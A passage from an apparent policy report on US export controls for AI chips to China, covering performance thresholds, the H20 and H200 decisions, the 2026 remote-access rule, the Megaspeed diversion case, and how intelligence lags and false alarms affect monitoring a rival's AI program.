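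BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it processes, and taking the highest result. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but half of that depends on skipping zeros, which BIS does not count. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4.

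| Chip | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |

The 2023 rule put the strictest controls on data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Lighter controls began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. News of the chip appeared in November 2023, before the rule took effect. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second, which it had reduced in the H800.

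The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP, which measures arithmetic but not memory bandwidth. BIS could not have fixed this by lowering the 2,400 threshold. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory for each new token, so memory bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP but 19% more memory bandwidth, so it was good for running models even though it was poor for training them. Running models became much more important with reasoning models such as R1, which produce long outputs.

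### Memory, foundries and the rest of the world

On December 2, 2024, BIS introduced new controls on chipmaking equipment, related software and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also added 140 companies and organizations to its Entity List of restricted buyers. The rules took effect immediately, with some compliance dates delayed to December 31 (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024).

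In 2022, officials assumed that China could not make advanced processors in quantity. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone weakened that belief in 2023, because the Chinese foundry SMIC had made its processor with a 7-nanometre process, much more advanced than the 14/16-nanometre limit that US controls aimed to impose. If Chinese foundries could make processors, Washington needed to restrict another input that they could not make, and memory was a sensible choice. But BIS did not restrict memory until about 15 months after the phone went on sale, and Chinese companies had been stockpiling it in the meantime. The new control also did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still ship the H20, which contained 96 gigabytes of it.

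The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reacted much faster after analysts found in October 2024 that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips, had made a component of a Huawei AI processor. An intermediary had apparently ordered it. Officials stopped assuming that they could rely on a customer's own account of what a chip was for. Three months after the discovery, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless a trusted designer or packager showed otherwise.

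In the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, BIS divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries could each import up to about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, though individual companies could qualify for more. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. It rested on the assumptions that chips would leak to China through third countries and that the United States had enough market power to decide where the world's largest AI data centres were built.

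BIS issued the rule five days before Donald Trump became president and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and US partners and allies before the withdrawal. The caps had never applied, so the administration could not have been responding to evidence about how they worked.

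### The H20, stopped and released

On April 9, 2025, eleven weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This time officials looked at memory bandwidth and link speed, which the total processing performance (TPP) score leaves out. The reasoning was sound, but by then the H20's specifications had been public for about 17 months and Nvidia had built up a large stock. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

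In July the government promised to grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of a trade deal that restored American access to Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China.

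The case for keeping China dependent on US technology rests on a real strategic assumption, but it contradicts the one behind the 2022 rules. If China's AI companies build everything on Nvidia's software, they may buy fewer Chinese chips, and Huawei may have less money to improve them. A planner could watch for this in Huawei's output and in Chinese companies' chip orders. But the government did not say what result would show that the strategy was failing. The trade negotiation had changed between April and July, but the H20 had not become any weaker.

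### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, about six weeks after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200 and AMD could sell it the comparable MI325X. The US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, remained off limits.

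The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into force on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out what an exporter must certify:

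- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- The sale will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to US customers for use in the United States.
- The chips will not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
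- An independent American laboratory has tested the chips in the United States before each shipment.

Under the 50% condition, China and Macau can receive at most a third of the combined shipments to the United States, China and Macau. For example, if Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau.

BIS set the 2026 thresholds to fit two chips it had already decided to allow. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, and Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the limits BIS set in 2023. The first condition of the 2026 rule prevents a repeat by barring new designs made only for export, but the rule permits a much better chip than the H20.

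The testing condition may also help the government collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges an import tariff instead. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and sending the chips to a laboratory in the United States makes them imports subject to the tariff. Chips for use in American data centres are exempt.

In the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the sales as necessary for the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a press statement that export controls should change with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, however, argues that the policy gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have,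 which helps it develop better frontier models, and that the licence conditions are hard to enforce.

The US approved H200 sales to China faster than the chips shipped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up licences. By mid-July BIS had approved around ten Chinese companies, but Kessler told a House committee that shipments were still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. If all ten companies received the maximum, the licences would cover about a million H200s. Amodei had defended export controls in 2025 by arguing that they could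 keep China from getting millions of chips, and licences on this scale would take China much of the way to that number.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason, although Beijing had been restricting imports. The US licensing policy stayed in place.

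### Chinese companies outside China

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule left some exporters unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied, and BIS took a year to address the problem. The requirement had its own section in the regulations until the diffusion rule moved part of it into the new worldwide system, which BIS later announced it would not enforce.

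On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for instance, needs a licence even if another Malaysian company does not. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argued that BIS had created a loophole by not enforcing the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) reported a claim that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips this way. Trump administration officials disputed that the loophole had ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

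The January 2026 rule partly supports the officials, because BIS explicitly kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers in third countries. But that does not show how exporters behaved. Exporters who believed they needed no licence would not have applied for one, so BIS would have had no application to deny. The guidance also let bona fide data-centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice", so clarifying the rule did not bring any chips back.

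### The rule of November 16, 2026

Even a perfectly enforced ban on sales to Chinese subsidiaries would have left those companies free to rent chips. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia without anyone shipping a chip to China.

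The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) largely ends the freedom of big users from embargoed countries to use advanced chips remotely. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" because a presidential order changed the term, but it covers ordinary AI chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers these chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in embargoed countries or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. These countries include China, Russia and Iran, and the rule treats Macau the same way. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

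"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 or H200 scores 15,832, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of them without exceeding the threshold. For Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, the limit is 333. BIS adds together the TPP of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million. That is above this threshold, so renting them abroad would now require a licence. But the official training run took 2.788 million chip hours, which 757 chips could complete in about 153 days if they ran equally efficiently. That many chips would fall below the threshold, so the developer would need no licence. The threshold should stop a company from quickly training a frontier model on one rented cluster. It will do less to stop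 a patient company from training a smaller model, or from running finished models on chips in several unconnected data centres.

The control continues to apply after a chip is sold. A data centre operator that bought chips for local customers must get a licence before it later sells a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users of shopping sites and social media, because it considers them a smaller security threat. An operator may find that exemption hard to police, since chips used to recommend videos could later be used to train a language model.

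The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The government thus has a prepared response, as adaptive planners recommend, but no stated trigger, because BIS does not say how much diversion would put a sixth country on the list.

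Exporters, foundries and data centres must check who their customers are and who owns those customers, directly or indirectly. Failing to ask does not protect them, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also narrowed the ways foundries and packagers can overcome the 2025 presumption that an advanced chip is restricted, and it formally repealed the diffusion rule 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce it.

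Under its text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirms was November 19. The text gives 90 days to obtain licences only to data centres that were already serving companies from embargoed countries. Early reports gave conflicting dates. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 16, said that the rule took effect immediately. Johnson's CyberScoop article *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) said that companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

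| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect, with a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power must have a licence to continue, or face future export restrictions |

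### What Congress wants to add

On January 12, 2026, ten months before BIS acted on rented chips, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler of New York had introduced the year before. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the act would let BIS directly regulate remote access through the internet or the cloud. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects it to require cloud providers to do more checks on foreign users. The Senate has not passed the act.

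The act would still matter after the November rule. BIS now regulates rented computing power through controls on the chips, so its authority depends on someone exporting or transferring a chip. A chip that stays in the United States does not clearly fall under those controls, even if a Chinese customer in Shanghai rents it. The Institute for Security and Technology describes access to computers in the United States as one of the act's targets.

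Senators have other proposals, according to ABC News. One would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips, another would have the Commerce Department track chips to detect diversion, and a third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Morgan Lewis also mentions a House bill, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, that could loosen or tighten the controls. Congressional review would make a sudden reversal like the one in July 2025 harder, but it would also delay BIS if it needed to act quickly.

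### Should the thresholds keep moving?

When BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, researchers at CNAS (2023) welcomed controls that would remain "a moving target", because AI chips were changing quickly. The H20 supports their view. A fixed threshold gives chip designers a specification to meet, and a fixed measure may stop reflecting what developers need, as TPP did when running reasoning models became important.

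Fixed thresholds have one advantage for a government that wants the largest possible lead, because they become stricter as chips improve, without any new rule. Nvidia's best chip in 2020 scored about 4,800, the limit set later. The H100 scored 3.3 times that limit and the B200 7.5 times. The H200 decision raised the limit to 21,000, which in effect restored the policy Sullivan had rejected in 2022, of keeping China a generation or so behind.

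Chip companies reply that they cannot plan around rules that change every year, because designing a chip takes years. Nvidia built the H20 to comply with one published rule, then wrote off billions when a letter replaced it. Foreign buyers who fear being cut off may also prefer a less capable supplier. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main American trade group, complained in January 2025 that officials were rushing out the diffusion rule days before a presidential transition without meaningful industry input. Data-centre operators have a similar complaint about the November rule, because some built their businesses on BIS's advice that cloud access was not an export. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

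Advance notice helps companies plan, but it also gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. This is one reason BIS often uses interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. However, companies then discover a rule's mistakes after it is in force.

A formula could give companies more certainty while still letting the limit change. BIS might, for example, allow sales of chips with up to a third of the TPP of the best chip on the American market, recalculate the limit every October, and allow only models already on sale in the United States. Under this hypothetical formula, the limit would have been about 5,300 when the H100 was the best chip and 12,000 once the B200 was available. Nvidia could forecast its Chinese market and would have no reason to design a chip just for China. BIS would still need to review whether TPP was the right measure, and a third might be too high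 if China were close to a breakthrough. Industry therefore has a much stronger case against unexplained reversals than against regular changes.

### Evidence, lobbying and bargaining

The dates of the rule changes help separate adaptation from politics, because a change should follow news about chips or China's abilities if officials were adapting, and talks or lobbying if they were bargaining.

| Change | What came before it | Delay | Likely main cause |
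|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 thresholds | The A800, with slower links | 11 months | Evidence |
| December 2024 memory controls | Huawei's 7-nanometre phone processor | 15 months | Evidence |
| January 2025 foundry checks | A TSMC component in a Huawei processor | 3 months | Evidence |
| April 2025 H20 stop | News of the H20's specifications | 17 months | Evidence, sharpened by DeepSeek |
| May 2025 diffusion withdrawal | A new president and protests from industry and allies | 4 months | Change of administration |
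| July 2025 H20 reversal | Talks over rare-earth magnets | Weeks | Bargaining and lobbying |
| December 2025 H200 decision | The Trump–Xi summit | 6 weeks | Bargaining and lobbying |
| May 2026 guidance | Doubt about the rule on subsidiaries | 12 months | Repair of an earlier decision |
| November 2026 rule | The House vote on remote access | 10 months | Evidence and political pressure |

The dates from which these delays are measured are partly a choice. The problem of rented chips, for example, was visible well before the House voted. Even so, the changes that followed technical evidence took three to 17 months, while the two large relaxations came within weeks of a negotiation. The government could act fast when the president wanted it to, so the time it takes to write a rule does not fully explain the slower cases.

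AsiaOne reports that the easing of the H200 rules followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Officials may have had good reason to listen, since Huang could have known better than they did how quickly Chinese chipmakers were improving. If that persuaded them, they could have published an estimate of Chinese chip output and said what level justified selling the H200. Instead they announced that the government would receive a 25% share of the revenue. That payment does not affect whether an H200 helps China's army, but it gives the US government a financial interest in continued sales.

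The November 2026 rule is harder to classify. It addresses a real weakness that policy analysts and members of Congress had described for some time, but it came a week after Huang resigned amid scrutiny of ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticized the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed.

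Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back those restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, officials already had grounds for suspicion but delayed for diplomatic reasons, and better intelligence about chip diversion would not have shortened the delay.

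## Megaspeed and the problem of seeing a rival's program late

Megaspeed International, the Singapore company behind the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick, rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to customers that include Chinese companies. US authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China in breach of export controls, but no court has found that it did, and the company says its business is lawful. American officials began investigating in 2024 and did not blacklist the company until November 2026. The case therefore provides dates for the two delays that shorten a planner's warning time, the observation lag and the decision lag.

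### From first suspicion to blacklist

Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023 and grew into the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that these imports did not match the capacity of the company's disclosed data centres.

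Such a mismatch is a useful signpost because chips need electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If a company imported that many and disclosed only 60 megawatts of capacity, it could run fewer than half of them at its disclosed sites. The rest might be in China, but they might also be in storage or in a building the company had not announced. The fact that Megaspeed had Chinese customers proved little about where its chips were, because Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad until the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the practice in November 2026.

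The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) adds that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

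Singapore's police and customs had started their own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025. They suspected false declarations about the purchase of servers, and wanted to know whether servers exported to Malaysia had gone on to another country. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), they first learned of American interest in the company about four months later, on June 24, the day of the US inspection. Singapore has since asked repeatedly for American help in getting information from Supermicro, a US server supplier, and says it has received little. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

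Malaysia was the last to act. *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (Chuah, 2026) reported that the country had no investigation under way on November 10, 2026, although Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate had reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025. Three days later, the trade ministry said it had never cleared either company and was reviewing whether anyone had improperly re-exported their chips. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) explains that Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips and has required one to re-export American AI chips only since July 2025. Permit records are therefore unlikely to show where the earlier shipments went.

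On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies, including a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, to the Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and should expect a refusal. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

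### Two delays with different remedies

If Megaspeed did divert chips, it could have started as early as March 2023, so the United States took at most 21 months to become suspicious. But the observation lag ends only with reliable detection. In November 2026 BIS was still describing a risk, so the lag has not ended, at least in public.

The decision lag is easier to measure. The listing came 17 months after the June 2025 inspection and 23 to 34 months after the investigation opened, depending on when in 2024 it began. Nvidia's decision to stop selling made the delay less harmful by cutting off the most important supply early, but it could not bring back any chips that had already left.

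Several officials wanted to act sooner. Senator Tom Cotton raised Megaspeed with Lutnick in a letter dated October 13, 2025 (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said White House and intelligence officials had been pressing the Commerce Department since that autumn. Bessent says in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the Treasury, Defense and State departments all favoured restrictions, but only Commerce could impose them.

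The Associated Press reported Trump's suggestion that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, which would make the delay deliberate. Another possible explanation is that prosecutors building a criminal case did not want another agency to act first. Curi and Caputo also cite a *New York Times* report that Kessler stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, and Democratic lawmakers are now examining Nvidia's influence. The diplomatic explanation has the most support, because the delay affected many companies besides Megaspeed. Before Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had last added anyone to the Entity List in October 2025. It had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia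 scandal* (2026).

Better customs data or quicker help for Singapore's police could have shortened the observation lag, but not a delay that officials chose for the sake of a trade truce. That choice may have been reasonable, but a planner still has to count the months it added, because a rival can use them regardless.

### How early a trigger has to be

A government that waits until its lead reaches the smallest length it can tolerate has waited too long, because the lead keeps shrinking while officials find out and respond. The trigger has to include that loss:

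*trigger* = *smallest tolerable lead* + *closing rate* × (*observation lag* + *decision lag*)

Suppose a government needs a lead of at least three months and its lead shrinks by one month every four months. If it takes four months to detect a change and eight to respond, the total lag is 12 months and the trigger is a reported lead of 3 + ¼ × 12 = 6 months. When analysts report a six-month lead, their information is four months old and the true lead is five months. The lead will have fallen to three months when the response takes effect eight months later.

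The table gives the trigger for other closing rates and lags, with the same three-month minimum.

| Closing rate | 6 months of lag | 12 months of lag | 24 months of lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead is stable | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| One month lost every four | 4.5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| One month lost every two | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |

If officials took 17 months to respond, as they did after the Megaspeed inspection, and needed seven months to notice the change, the right-hand column would apply. A government with an eight-month lead would then be too late at either closing rate.

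The closing rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The estimates for DeepSeek's V3 and V4 suggest a rate near zero, but they came from such different methods that the real rate could easily be higher. The formula also assumes that the lead shrinks steadily. If a rival stole a leading model's weights, the lead could vanish in a day. A trigger based on the length of the lead would give no warning of this, so protection against theft has to be in place beforehand.

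### When the alarm is probably false

An early trigger also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is running a secret frontier project. A monitoring system catches 80% of such projects, but raises a false alarm in 20% of cases where there is no project. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a real project and produce 80 alarms. The other 900 would produce 180 false alarms. Of the 260 alarms, 80 would be true, or 31%.

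This result surprises people because a system that catches 80% of projects sounds reliable. An alarm still raises the probability of a real project from 10% to 31%, which could justify minor steps, such as closer surveillance or a rehearsal of the government's response. A major step would be justified only if ignoring a real project would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm.

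Officials can make a better judgment by waiting for more evidence. If a second, independent sign with the same error rates also appears, the probability rises to 64%. Two news stories about the same leaked memo would not count as independent signs. At the closing rate in the example, waiting three months would shrink the lead by three-quarters of a month, so the original trigger would have to move from six months to 6.75.

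Better monitoring helps most when it reduces false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would also raise the probability to 64%, while catching every real project with the false-alarm rate still at 20% would raise it to only 36%.

### What analysts can watch

Analysts who want to follow a rival's AI program have several kinds of evidence, with different blind spots:

| What they watch | What it can show | What it can miss |
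|---|---|---|
| Public models | Ability on tests, soon after release | Models the developer has not released |
| Chip shipments | How much hardware a country is acquiring | False declarations and older stockpiles |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and expansion | What the chips inside are doing |
| Power use | Whether a site could run a very large cluster | Small sites, or sites with their own generators |
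| Procurement records | Named buyers, chip models and prices | Private and secret purchases |
| Hiring and publications | Where researchers gather and what they study | Teams that have stopped publishing |

Satellite images are valuable because developers control most other information about their data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats the images as an independent check on company statements. Using procurement records, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. Such records can identify a buyer with ties to China's defence industry, which satellite images cannot.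 However, 56 chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

In July 2022, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a "watchboard" to combine some of these signs (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *China's Advanced AI Research*, 2022). It would be a database of Chinese laboratories and researchers with automatic alerts. Software would search journals, news and websites for 100 to 200 key terms. Analysts would also look for broader indicators, such as growing concentrations of computing power, unusual purchases, and prominent researchers or lines of research disappearing from public view. The watchboard would have a staff of 11, most of whom would read Chinese.

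Hannas and colleagues describe one success and one failure from their early work. They found signs that Xiamen University had resumed research toward general AI after an outside survey had dropped it from a list of such programs. But they missed the rise of Wuhan as an AI centre, although nobody had hidden it. A school at Wuhan University had published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 than any other institution in their data. They had also seen a $10.2 million brain-mapping grant to a Wuhan professor, about 87 times the average for related projects in 2018, but left it out of their totals as an outlier.

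The key terms could also have missed important work. The first draft of the list, written four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, included "mind uploading" and "brain in a vat" but had no entry for large language models. Designers build a watchboard around what they expect to see, so somebody has to regularly review the anomalies it discards.

### Could a government hide a frontier project?

A secret project would be easiest to find if it needed one enormous building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously. It cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that level, probably an undercount because it omits many company-owned and Chinese sites. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals draw similar loads. By the same ratio, the cluster that trained DeepSeek's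 V3 would need only about two megawatts.

Analysts need a tip before they search for a secret data centre, because there are so many ordinary ones that a blind search would mostly produce false alarms. Suppose one of 1,325 data centres is secret, and a test flags 80% of secret sites but also 5% of ordinary ones. The test would flag about 66 ordinary data centres, and each flagged site would have only about a 1% chance of being the secret one. *How to Catch a GPU* makes a similar point about signals intelligence, which can look for network traffic typical of large training runs but is "a confirmation tool, not a search tool".

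The tip might come from an employee or a supplier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that documents from companies that equip data centres could help reveal hidden ones. It also says that some detection methods would probably struggle with well-hidden sites and with training spread over many small clusters. However, spreading the work out would probably require many accomplices, any of whom might talk. A single cluster of 100,000 H100s would be conspicuous on an electricity grid, but a government might power it with reactors like those on aircraft carriers. Secrecy is therefore most plausible for projects of moderate size, which matter more as training methods become more efficient.

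### Counting chips that nobody declared

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because smugglers don't file accurate records. CNAS (2025) used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would be 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

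The research group Epoch AI found that indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also allows for undetected smuggling and estimates a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million with 90% confidence, with a median of 660,000. Epoch's comparison of the documented cases with China's other sources implies that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal purchase or domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's total at the median, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end.

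Amodei argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. At roughly $20,000 a chip, the price implied by reports about DeepSeek's chip stock, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $13 billion, which is between his two figures. Smuggling on that scale would be substantial, though it would not give China millions of chips.

Trade statistics can be used to look for smuggling without starting from known cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, since a smuggler has more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit. C4ADS found much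 stronger evidence of diversion, but only for 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap, so planners have to choose between a small proven total and a much larger estimate.

### How long is the lead?

Estimates of the US lead depend heavily on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's V4 was about two months behind on the benchmarks the company reported, three to six months behind in reasoning by the company's own account, and about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. These figures cover one company's model, released in April 2026, so they are only a rough guide to China's position now.

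Whether a government with the six-month trigger in the earlier example should act would depend on how it measures its lead. If the measure shows a lead of two months, it should have acted long ago; if six, it has just reached the trigger; and if eight, it still has time. Officials who choose the measure after seeing the results can justify whatever they already wanted to do, so the trigger has to specify which test to use.

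All these estimates describe released models. A developer can use a new model internally for months before selling it, and a model that speeds up AI research may be most valuable while only its developer has it. Suppose a Chinese model comes out three months after an American model of equal ability. If the American company had used its model internally for four months and the Chinese company for two, the real lead was 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 months. If the Chinese company had instead used its model internally for six months, the real lead would have been one month. Outsiders would see the same three-month gap in both cases.

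American companies have reasons to delay a release, including safety tests and a shortage of chips to serve customers. A Chinese company might delay to avoid provoking tighter controls, or because the state wanted the model for itself. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a member of the US–China Commission, which advises Congress, told a think-tank audience in May 2025 that he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain", and that Americans should always assume so. This is a sensible reason to hedge, but it is weak as an assessment because no observation could disprove it, and a planner who held it consistently would always conclude that the trigger had been met.

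### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

American intelligence made both kinds of error about the Soviet Union in just over a decade. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. On September 20, the Central Intelligence Agency wrote that the Soviets might have one by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953.

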